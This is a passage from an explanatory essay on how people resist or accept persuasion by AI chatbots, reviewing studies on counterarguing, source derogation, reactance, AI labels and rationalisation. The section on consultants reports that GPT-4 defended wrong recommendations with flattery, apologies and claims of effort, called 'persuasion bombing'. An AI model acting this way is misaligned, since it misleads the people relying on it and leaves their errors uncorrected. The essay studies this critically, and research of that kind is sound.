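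Harder scrutiny can be reasonable, since a claim that conflicts with everything a person knows is more likely to be wrong than one that fits. But it means an argument has to be better to impress an opponent than to impress a supporter.

Arguing back can also change how sure people are without changing what they think. Tormala and Petty (2002), in *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger*, asked students to list counterarguments to a proposal for compulsory final exams. They told some students that the arguments for the proposal were strong and told others that the same arguments were weak. Students became more certain of their original view if they believed they had fought off a strong attack, but not if they believed the attack was weak, presumably because beating a weak argument proves little. In later experiments with Joshua Clarkson, Tormala and Petty found that students who came to think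 they had defended their view badly became less certain of it, even though they had not given it up.

Most people would probably see a chatbot that produces evidence on demand as a strong opponent, so someone who argues with one and holds firm might leave surer of their view. But if they couldn't answer half of its points, they might leave with doubts and be easier to persuade next time. The usual before-and-after rating would show no change in either case.

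### Corrections rarely backfire

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reported that a correction can strengthen the belief it was meant to correct. Students read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some versions added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction there. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely than those who didn't to believe that Iraq had had such weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue against an unwelcome correction so vigorously that they end up with more reasons for their belief than they started with. In their second study, however, the correction about Iraq no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole, though a correction about tax cuts did.

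Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose polarised issues, where corrections should be most likely to backfire by strengthening the false belief, and found none that did. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own side.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock found much the same with persuasive messages in general. His book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) draws on many randomised survey experiments, in which supporters and opponents of a policy typically moved in the same direction by similar, small amounts. If supporters start at 80 out of 100 and opponents at 20, and an argument for the policy moves both up by 5 points, they end at 85 and 25, still 60 points apart. Anyone who looks only at the gap will conclude that the argument failed.

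People can find flaws in an argument and still move towards its conclusion. They may give some weight to an argument they judge to be poor, and if they find two flaws in a case with five points, they still have three points to deal with. Taber and Lodge's finding that students with strong views became more extreme after reading a balanced set of arguments is harder to reconcile with Coppock's results. But they did not compare these students with a group who read nothing. Coppock's evidence is the better guide because it comes from experiments with such comparisons.

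Political conversations with AI fit the same pattern. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, and also shifted opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. Chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the research, told AFP that this goes against the prevailing view that motivated reasoning makes people ignore facts that conflict with their loyalties. Opponents may well have argued with these chatbots, but on average they still moved towards the side the chatbot was arguing for.

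### Arguing less with a machine

Counterarguing also takes effort, and people may not think a machine is worth it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on this question that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Tomaino and Jung told some of them that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to persuade participants of the opposite of their initial opinion.

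Tomaino and Jung found that people who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Their messages contained less open disagreement, fewer negations, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer reasons for their own position.

In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than a person. Tomaino reports that many said an AI cannot really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in its code. Tomaino and Jung propose that people get some satisfaction from changing another person's mind, and put less effort into arguing when they see no chance of doing so.

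They tested the explanation by altering the situation in three ways:

- **A persuadable AI.** When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, people argued with it more and its advantage over the supposed human shrank. This suggests that the belief about persuadability was doing some of the work.
- **A goal.** The same happened when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. People who have another reason to argue no longer need the hope of an easy win.
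- **No chance to reply.** When participants received a one-way message that they could not answer, the AI lost its relative advantage.

The one-way message helps rule out the simpler explanation that people just trust AI more, because then the AI label should have helped whether or not they could reply. Some evidence does support that explanation, though. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that Tormala and Lu found people are more receptive to opposing messages if they think an AI wrote them. People consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Both findings could be right, because people can be willing to hear a message without being persuaded by it.

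Tomaino's account of why arguing protects people does not separate counterarguing from bolstering. In Tomaino's example, one person says that evening exercise relieves stress and improves sleep, and the other replies that it is easier to get motivated in the morning. This reply bolsters the case for morning exercise by giving a new reason for it, but does not address the points about stress and sleep. Tomaino thinks arguing makes people resistant because each rebuttal forces them to find another reason for their existing position. If so, much of what people lose by not arguing with an AI may be this bolstering.

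It is reasonable for people to think an AI is hard to persuade. In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders conceded in 17 of 178 conversations (about 10 per cent), and AI persuaders in 12 of 677 (about 2 per cent). Everyday assistants that aren't arguing for a position are different, since developers often make chatbots agreeable.

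Tomaino's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much protection people lose. Most people also have little at stake in when they exercise.

### When the human label persuades more

Experiments on more serious beliefs have not found the same advantage for AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held with a language model that argued against it. The researchers described the model to some as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. Confidence in the beliefs fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

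In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected a chatbot to be more persuasive when it was labelled as an AI than when it was presented as a human, partly because they thought people would feel less threatened by an AI and so argue less. They recruited British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and asked them to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants then debated it with a language model over three rounds. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only in office hours. A control group talked to the model about their experiences with the fire department. The final sample was 554 people.

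Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 percentage points in the AI group and about 13 in the supposed human group, and rose by just under 1 in the control group. People counterargued slightly more with the AI, but the difference was not reliable. They also saw the AI as less neutral and as a greater threat to their freedom and self-image.

| Experiment | Supposed human partner | Subject | Which label moved people more |
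|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | another participant | everyday opinions | AI |
| *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* | an expert | conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | no significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | a student, journalist or trainee social worker | conspiracy theories about COVID-19 | human |

The human partners in these experiments differ more than the AI ones, and I would look there first for an explanation.

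Most people are readier to argue with another participant who disagrees about exercise, whom they see as an equal, than with an expert or a trainee practising how to talk about difficult subjects. Ballot and colleagues ask whether their result came from distrust of the AI or from the unusual neutrality of the human roles they had invented. They also had to exclude 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been easier to convince.

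The experiments also measured arguing differently. Ballot and colleagues asked people afterwards whether they had looked for flaws, whereas Tomaino and Jung examined what people typed. People can look for flaws silently, so someone who doesn't contradict an AI may still disagree with it. Tomaino and Jung's result probably applies best to casual subjects, where people argue largely to win. It does not establish that people are generally less wary with AI.

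People can also keep their view without answering an AI's objections. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 American adults made a choice in a hypothetical dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and then read an AI response. If the response agreed with their reasoning, they became more confident in their choice, but if it disagreed, their confidence did not significantly fall. The disagreement may have had so little effect because dilemmas like these have no right answer and give an AI few facts to use.

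### When people argue with AI anyway

People with strong beliefs do argue with chatbots. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts of conversations with DebunkBot, a chatbot that tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Resistance was central to the conversations of participants who were most invested in a theory. One told the chatbot, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." This is hard to rebut because it attacks the chatbot's judgment rather than its evidence. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to check whether such conversations strengthen the beliefs of people who resist. Tormala and Petty's results suggest they could.

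People's opinions can shift even when they defend their own side. In the experiment reported in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some participants argued for the position they already held while an AI argued against it. Their opinions became less polarised than those of people who wrote an essay without an AI partner, by 0.43 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who argued with the AI ended up less polarised than about two thirds of the essay writers. Giving reasons for their own view ought to have protected the participants, but they also read the AI's reasons against it.

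Being right helps people resist an AI's arguments, but they still gave way more often than not in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. AI persuaders in the study argued with people who had given a different answer to a question. On the first trials, people were on average about 90 per cent sure of their answers. The AI won 82 per cent of these arguments when it defended the true answer and 60 per cent when it defended the false one. Human persuaders who defended the false answer on first trials succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

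One possible reason is that an AI raises more points than a person can answer. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that coached human experts could match an AI when it was limited to human speed and message length. But volume cannot be the whole explanation. In *Just the Facts* (2026), cutting the AI's claims from about 26 per conversation to about 18 did not detectably weaken its effect, while removing facts made it much less effective. Still, 18 claims are far more than most people could rebut in one sitting.

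### Consultants who challenged a language model

All of these persuaders had instructions to change people's minds. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes what happened when people challenged a model that was supposed to be helping them. Kate Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management and her colleagues tracked 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

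When consultants questioned a recommendation, the model responded with more supporting statistics. If they pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. If they continued, it used a wider range of tactics, combining claims to credibility, further reasoning and attempts at rapport. It defended its recommendations this way even when they were wrong. Kellogg and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". These consultants would have been roughly right to believe that an AI cannot be persuaded.

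A study like this can show that the pattern occurs in realistic work, among professionals who are trying to check an answer. It is much weaker evidence about causes. The consultants chose when to object, and probably objected most when the task was difficult or the answer looked poor, so those conversations may have differed in other ways too. Long conversations may also produce more varied replies whatever the user types. To test these explanations, researchers would have to assign challenges at random and compare the replies that followed. They would need to include challenges to correct answers as well as incorrect ones, because a model should defend a correct answer against a mistaken objection. They would also need to record whether people accepted answers they would otherwise have rejected, since a reply can sound persuasive without changing anyone's mind.

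GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may respond to challenges differently. The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat makes sense either way, because a consultant who checks an objection against a spreadsheet or with a colleague can judge it before the model answers.

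## When do people reject the source instead of the argument?

The bacon eater who says "That agency thinks everything causes cancer" is using source derogation, which means criticizing the source without addressing the message. The complaint is partly true, because the agency mostly reviews things already suspected of causing cancer and so reports a lot of hazards. But this doesn't show that the agency is wrong about processed meat.

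*The Cognitive Processes Mediating Acceptance of Advertising* (Wright, 1973) describes how advertising works through the thoughts people have in response to it. Viewers may argue with the claims, think of reasons to support them, or dismiss the advertiser. Wright treated dismissing the source as a substitute for counterarguing that takes less effort. People have to find a flaw in an argument to counter it, but they only need an opinion of the source to dismiss it, and they may have held that opinion for years. It also lets them reject every point in a message, including those they haven't read. Dismissing the source is therefore probably tempting when an AI makes more than 20 claims in one conversation.

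The drawback of rejecting only the source is that the argument remains unanswered. Since the 1940s, psychologists have discussed a possible "sleeper effect", in which a message from an untrustworthy source becomes more persuasive over time, perhaps because people remember the claim but no longer connect it with its source. Researchers have often failed to reproduce the effect, so it is a risk rather than a reliable outcome. Someone who has found a flaw in the claim itself should be less vulnerable to it.

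### Recognising a persuasion attempt

People often turn against a source when they notice that it is trying to persuade them. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), Marian Friestad and Peter Wright propose that people respond to persuasion by drawing on what they know about the topic, the persuader, and persuasion itself, such as which tactics sellers use and why. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a coat suits her. If she takes this as an honest opinion, it is a reason to buy the coat. If she recognises it as something assistants say to everyone, she no longer treats it as evidence about the coat, and she may trust the assistant less.

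A customer who sees through the compliment may still buy the coat because she likes it. Friestad and Wright were describing how people cope with persuasion while pursuing their own goals.

Most adults have decades of experience dealing with shop assistants but very little with chatbots, so they may not know which tactics to look for or who gave the chatbot its instructions.

### When a message feels like an order

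The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. It predicts that people will try to restore a threatened freedom, sometimes by doing exactly what they were told not to do, and that their reaction will be stronger the more they value the freedom.

For a long time, researchers inferred reactance from its effects instead of measuring it. In *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005), James Dillard and Lijiang Shen compared four accounts of what it consists of: anger, negative thoughts about the message, both working separately, or an inseparable blend of the two. They gave students forceful or mild messages about flossing and drinking, and the blend fitted the results best. Stephen Rains tested the accounts again in a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants, and the blend also fitted best there.

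So reactance includes arguing back. The bacon eater who is "sick of people telling me what to eat" is probably also thinking of objections.

A chatbot can make people feel that their freedom is threatened. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people in the United States to imagine they were about to do something unwise, such as eating a fast-food meal despite high blood pressure, and to tell a chatbot about it. A blunt chatbot told them what not to do and what to do instead, while a polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative. On a seven-point scale, people rated the blunt chatbot's threat to their freedom at 2.75 and the polite one's at 2.00. They also found the blunt one less persuasive (2.62 against 3.44).

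All of these ratings are low, as you would expect when people only imagine wanting the burger, but the gap between them matters more than their level. A developer can instruct an AI to stay polite through a million conversations, which no team of human canvassers could do, so reactance will not protect people much against a well-designed persuader. Some participants found the polite chatbot boring, however, so it may lose some of its audience.

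Rudeness may reduce an AI's persuasiveness more than a person's. In an interview in To Vima, David Rand described experiments, not yet written up, in which people talked to a chatbot about conspiracy theories they believed. When they knew it was an AI, a condescending chatbot was somewhat worse at reducing their belief than a neutral or affirming one. Condescension made no difference when they thought they were talking to an expert.

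### What an AI label does

If people distrust AI as a persuader, labeling a message as AI-written should make it less persuasive. Several governments have proposed or adopted rules that require such labels, though the labels also serve other purposes, such as letting people know what they are reading.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or importing medicines. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another was told that a human policy expert had written it, and the third saw no label. Of the people who saw a label, 92 per cent believed it.

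Support for the policies moved by 9.74 percentage points on average. The shift was about 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, and practically the same as with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

This result limits how large the effect of an AI label could be, but it doesn't prove that labels have no effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI label compared with no label runs from 1.73 points less persuasion to 1.96 points more. A loss of 1.73 points would be about 18 per cent of the message's 9.74-point effect. Compared with the human label, the interval extends to a loss of 2.89 points, or about 30 per cent. No label is the better baseline for judging a labelling law, because most human writing would still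 be unlabelled.

The true percentages could be somewhat higher, because the study had no control group to show how much of the 9.74 points was persuasion.

There are other reasons not to apply the result everywhere. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that people rarely discuss, so that the messages could change opinions, and calling the AI an "expert" may have made it seem more credible. Among older participants, the AI label made the messages less persuasive than the human label did. The data are from 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

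Other researchers have found a penalty for AI authorship, but they have often measured how people rate a message or its author, not whether the message changes their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments to be less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. In another experiment, people who learnt that an AI had written some advice rated the author as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. Ratings of a message do not reliably predict how much it changes people's minds, and someone can find an argument mechanical but still end up agreeing with it.

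### When AI seems the more neutral messenger

An AI label can even make a message more persuasive if the human alternative looks worse. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) is based on this idea and reports four preregistered studies with about 2,100 people in all. Participants read a message that opposed their own view on a subject such as universal healthcare, vaccination or gun control. Everyone in a study read the same text, but some thought it came from an AI and others from a person or group.

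People in the vaccination study saw the AI as better informed and more neutral. They were also more receptive to its message, more willing to share it and more interested in learning about the other side. In the gun control study, people felt slightly warmer towards their opponents when they thought an AI had written the message, rating them at about 41 on a feeling thermometer, compared with 36 when they thought an advocacy group had written it.

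The AI's advantage depends a good deal on which human source it is compared with. An advocacy group exists to persuade people, and the vaccination message was attributed to a social media influencer, so an AI could easily seem more neutral than either. In the two healthcare studies, people rated ChatGPT's persuasive intent nearly the same (5.17 and 5.26), but they rated the human source's at 5.59 when it was another participant and 6.54 when it was an expert. The AI's advantage was larger over the expert mainly because people thought the expert was trying harder to persuade them. In Friestad and Wright's terms, the human source activated people's persuasion knowledge more than the AI did.

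People can be receptive without changing their minds, and Lu and colleagues call their evidence on attitude change preliminary. Tormala told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the research does not address whether the information is accurate, so the same openness could help misinformation spread.

In the debates about COVID-19, by contrast, people saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed humans. Ballot and colleagues suggest that bad experiences with chatbots and negative news coverage have made people more cautious, especially about their health. That is plausible, since two of the AI models in the studies by Lu and colleagues were Bard and PaLM 2, Google systems from 2023, when fewer people had first-hand experience with chatbots. But a trainee social worker also seems more neutral than an influencer, which could explain the difference even if public opinion has not changed.

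### Disapproving of the outreach and being moved by it

In most of these experiments, people judge a message they have already agreed to read. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked what people think of AI political outreach itself. In February and March 2026, they ran the same preregistered experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted to talk to people like them. The campaign was described as wanting either to inform people or to persuade them, and as using either human campaigners or an AI chatbot.

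The table shows how much each change moved the average answer on seven-point scales.

| Judgement | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens my freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| I would avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
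| Poor opinion of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willing to take part | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 | no significant difference |

Open persuasion and the use of AI each made the outreach about half a point less acceptable, but apparently for different reasons. Open persuasion made people feel that the campaign was threatening their freedom, as reactance theory predicts. The use of AI had a much smaller effect on that feeling. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think people object to AI because they see a machine as the wrong sort of agent for political conversation, since nobody can hold it to account as they could a volunteer at the door.

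The researchers expected AI to make a persuasive campaign feel even more threatening, but this did not happen in either country. In Britain, the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade partly overlapped on several measures, so the combined effect of a persuasive chatbot was smaller than the sum of the two.

People were also no less willing to talk to the chatbot than to a human campaigner, although they approved of it less. In Britain, those who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively better to the chatbot on this measure, perhaps because they find it easier to disagree with something that will not be offended.

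People can object to AI outreach and still be persuaded by a message labeled as coming from AI. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, an AI label did not weaken messages on questions such as whether colleges should pay athletes. Whether a campaign should send chatbots to voters is a separate question about how politics ought to work, and the answer has no bearing on whether athletes should be paid. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants never saw an argument, so they had only the practice of AI outreach to judge.

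People can feel threatened by a source and still be persuaded by it. In Ballot and colleagues' study, participants found the AI more threatening to their freedom than a supposed human, but it still weakened their belief in the conspiracy theory.

Disapproval could still harm a campaign in a way that persuasion experiments don't measure. A voter might move a little towards the campaign's position on housing, but think less of the organisation and delete its next message unread. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured what people said they would do, so the size of this harm in a real campaign is unknown.

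### Telling people that the chatbot is on the other side

An AI label identifies a message's source as an AI without accusing it of anything. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of accusing an LLM of political bias.

The 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. Each discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds. The model had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

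Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned people at random to one of four groups:

- **No warning.** These participants saw only a waiting screen.
- **A general warning.** They read that AI systems may still be biased, despite efforts to make them balanced, and are not a definitive source of truth.
- **A light partisan warning.** They read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's side and that its answers might too.
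- **A strong partisan warning.** They read the same text, along with facts that tied Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the other party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its politicians.

Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points without a warning, by 0.93 after the light partisan warning and by 0.86 after the strong one. The strong warning therefore reduced persuasion by

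(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28 per cent,

with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16 to 40 per cent. The light warning reduced it by 23 per cent. The general warning made no detectable difference.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also counted full reversals, in which people went from at least moderately agreeing with the belief to not agreeing with it, or to agreeing with the economists. Without a warning, 34.4 per cent of people did this, compared with 22.1 per cent after the strong partisan warning. The warning worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, and on strong and weak supporters of each party. How much people trusted AI beforehand made no reliable difference either.

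The 28 per cent may be too low, because the study had no control group to measure how far ratings would have drifted towards the middle without a conversation. If drift accounted for a hypothetical 0.2 points in both groups, the conversation itself would have moved people by 1.00 point without a warning and 0.66 with one, a reduction of 34 per cent. But people read the warning just before a single conversation, and its effect might fade with regular use of the chatbot.

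If source derogation is a way to avoid effort, people who have just been warned that ChatGPT is biased against them should write less and brush its arguments aside. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare the study's transcripts in pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. After the strong warning, people wrote more and argued more, but they were not clearly more dismissive. Tomaino and Jung found that people argue less with an AI than with a person on everyday subjects, but it seems that a warning about partisan bias can prompt them to argue.

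This fits poorly with Wright's account of derogation as an easier substitute for counterarguing. It looks more like reactance as Dillard and Shen describe it, in which hostility and objections occur together. The experiment cannot show how much of the lost persuasion was due to the extra arguing, because DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned who got a warning but not how much each person argued. Some participants may also have privately dismissed the chatbot but replied civilly because they were being paid to finish the conversation.

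### Why a general warning fails

General warnings showed the same weakness in another experiment, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave people a one-sided article, produced with ChatGPT, in favour of cutting taxes for companies and the rich. A passage explaining that AI can be biased and can state falsehoods lowered people's trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning, whereas correcting the article's claims did.

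One likely reason is that a general warning does not tell people which way to adjust. Someone who knows that their bathroom scales read 2 kg too heavy can subtract 2 kg, but someone who knows only that the scales are sometimes wrong has little choice but to use the number they see. A partisan warning tells people the direction of the error, and in this experiment they also had a reason to dislike that direction.

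Whether people reject a source may also depend on the kind of fault it is accused of. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which attacks on a scientist's honesty, such as pointing out a conflict of interest, reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as challenging the claims directly. Calling the scientist sloppy had no effect. Warning people that AI makes mistakes is closer to calling it sloppy, while warning them that it favours the other party is closer to questioning its honesty. This distinction would also help explain why calling the speaker stupid did so little for the students in Cameron and colleagues' experiment.

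In their first experiment, with 292 people, Ecker and colleagues found that revealing a source's conflict of interest made people rely less on its false claim. Correcting the claim worked better, and doing both worked best. People need to know what is wrong with a claim, and they don't learn that from an attack on its source.

### "You're only a machine"

People can also turn against a chatbot without any warning. In the University of Michigan study of hypothetical dilemmas, by Atakan Atamer and colleagues, an AI's disagreement did not significantly lower people's confidence. But Gadget reports that people the AI disagreed with were more likely than those it agreed with to see it as machine-like and poor at understanding emotions, and were less interested in using it for such conversations again.

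This looks like source derogation. The AI was a machine in both conditions, but participants seem to have held this against it mainly when it disagreed with them. But participants formed these opinions after reading the replies, and a reply that challenges someone's reasoning about a cheating partner may actually sound colder than one that supports it. The study also cannot show that the low opinion of the AI kept participants' confidence up.

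If people judge chatbots this way, they will tend to go back to the ones that agree with them. A developer who makes a chatbot more willing to disagree could lose users without changing many minds.

Wardle and colleagues found that believers in conspiracy theories who argued with DebunkBot often made a different complaint, accusing it of human failings such as naivety and gullibility. One told it that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". This criticism has some basis, because a language model does depend on what other people have written. But someone who would say the same about every document the chatbot could cite can use it to dismiss any evidence.

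### When rejecting the source protects people

Whether it makes sense to discount a source depends on whether the source would have said the same thing if it were false. In terms of odds,

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance the source says it if true ÷ chance the source says it if false).

Suppose the bacon eater thinks it equally likely that a new brand of bacon is safe or unsafe, so the odds are 1 to 1. A chatbot run by the manufacturer will call it safe in either case. The fraction is 1, and the eater should learn nothing from the chatbot's word. An independent laboratory might call it safe 90 per cent of the time if it is, and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. The fraction is then 3, and the eater should now think it 75 per cent likely that the bacon is safe. (These figures are invented.)

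This applies to claims that rest on the source's word. If the manufacturer's chatbot cites a published trial, the eater can read the trial, and its quality does not depend on who cited it. The chatbot may have left out five other trials that found the opposite, so the eater has a reason to look for other trials, but not to assume that this one is wrong.

Source rejection therefore protects people best when they cannot check a claim themselves and know that the source has an interest in it. People can rarely learn of such an interest from an AI label, because the manufacturer's chatbot, a political campaign's chatbot and a careful research assistant would all carry the same one. Most of Gallegos and colleagues' participants seem to have given the label little weight, which was not necessarily careless. A label that named whoever had paid for or instructed the AI would be more useful.

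The partisan warnings gave people a motive to distrust ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was defending the economists' consensus under instructions not to invent evidence, so the warnings left more people with their misconceptions. They would presumably have worked as well against a chatbot that was lying, because they contained no information about rent control or taxes.

DiGiuseppe and Robison used only factual statements about Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised their party. By choosing which facts to present, the researchers could make the same chatbot look like an opponent to either side. A politician whose policy rests on a mistake could use the same method against any AI that points out the mistake.

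## How do people rationalise and intellectualise?

A bacon eater who trusts the cancer agency and finds no flaw in its figures may still want to keep eating bacon. They can rationalise the habit by coming up with reasons for it afterwards, or intellectualise the agency's finding by treating it as abstract science. Both ideas come from psychoanalysis, but most experiments on rationalisation grew out of two later theories, cognitive dissonance and motivated reasoning.

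### Discomfort as a motive

Leon Festinger proposed in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) that people find it unpleasant to hold two conflicting thoughts. He called the feeling dissonance, and thought people relieve it by changing one of the thoughts or by adding others. Textbooks often express its strength as a ratio:

dissonance = D ÷ (D + C),

where D is the total importance of the thoughts that conflict with what a person does, and C is the total importance of those that support it.

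Suppose the thought about cancer has an importance of 4 and the eater's reasons for eating bacon also add up to 4. The ratio is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. The eater then recalls that bacon is full of protein and that their grandfather ate it until he was ninety. If these thoughts add 8, the ratio falls to 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25. The numbers are invented, and no scale exists for measuring importance, but the example shows how someone could halve the discomfort without addressing the finding.

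In the classic experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs. They paid some of the students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. On a scale from −5 to 5, students who had not lied rated the tasks −0.45, those paid $20 rated them −0.05, and those paid $1 rated them 1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the students who got $1 eased their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been quite enjoyable.

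Daryl Bem later offered an explanation that doesn't assume people feel discomfort. People often work out their own attitudes from what they do, so a student might reason, "I said it was fun for only a dollar, so I must have liked it."

### Building a case that looks reasonable

Dissonance theory explains why people are motivated to change their minds, but explains little about how they do it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, tried to explain how. She distinguished the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. People with the second goal search their memory for beliefs that support the conclusion they want, and may combine these into new theories. They accept the conclusion only if their justification seems likely to convince a neutral observer.

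People who rationalise feel objective because each step resembles ordinary reasoning. They don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they would have used a different part if they had wanted a different conclusion. For example, when researchers told some people that caffeine was unhealthy and others that it was healthy, the first group remembered consuming it less often. Someone who eats bacon might similarly remember having it for breakfast less often after hearing that it is unhealthy.

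What people already know limits how far they can rationalise. Students who came to believe that introverts do better academically rated themselves as less extraverted than students who had heard the opposite, but they still rated themselves as extraverts. In Kunda's view, people often have to accept a conclusion they dislike because they cannot build a good enough case against it.

Her earlier experiment, published in 1987, is closer to the bacon eater's situation. Men and women read an article that said caffeine was a serious health risk for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but among the men, heavy and light consumers did not differ. If heavy consumers were sceptical only because they knew more about caffeine, the men who consumed a lot should have been sceptical too.

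The motive is rarely this easy to isolate. Two people can judge the same evidence differently because they started with different beliefs, even if neither cares which belief is right. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists how to tell motivated reasoning from other processes as one of the field's three main open questions. It is also unclear which motives matter most. A coffee drinker may resist a health warning because it spoils the pleasure of coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of who they are.

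### How rationalisation differs from rebuttal

A rationalisation can use the same words as a rebuttal, but the difference shows in how the person responds when the reason turns out to be wrong. If the eater's objection about smoking was a real rebuttal, learning that researchers adjusted for smoking gives them a reason to reconsider. An eater who moves straight on to the grandfather, and then to the better ham at the butcher's, was probably never relying on that objection.

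An AI persuader could therefore refute every reason a person gives without changing their view. But if Kunda is right, people also need a justification they find convincing, and a persuader that keeps refuting their reasons may eventually leave them without one.

People can produce reasons for views they never held. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked passers-by how far they agreed with various moral statements. They then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements on the form and asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had first said. Those arguments cannot have been the reasons for their original answers. The participants also had no obvious wish to reach the reversed conclusion, so giving reasons readily does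 not prove motivated reasoning.

### Dissonance in 39 laboratories

Festinger and Carlsmith's method developed into the induced-compliance experiment, in which people argue for something they oppose. Later researchers usually varied how free people were to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. According to dissonance theory, people who feel free to refuse should change their attitudes more, because they cannot blame the experimenter for what they argued.

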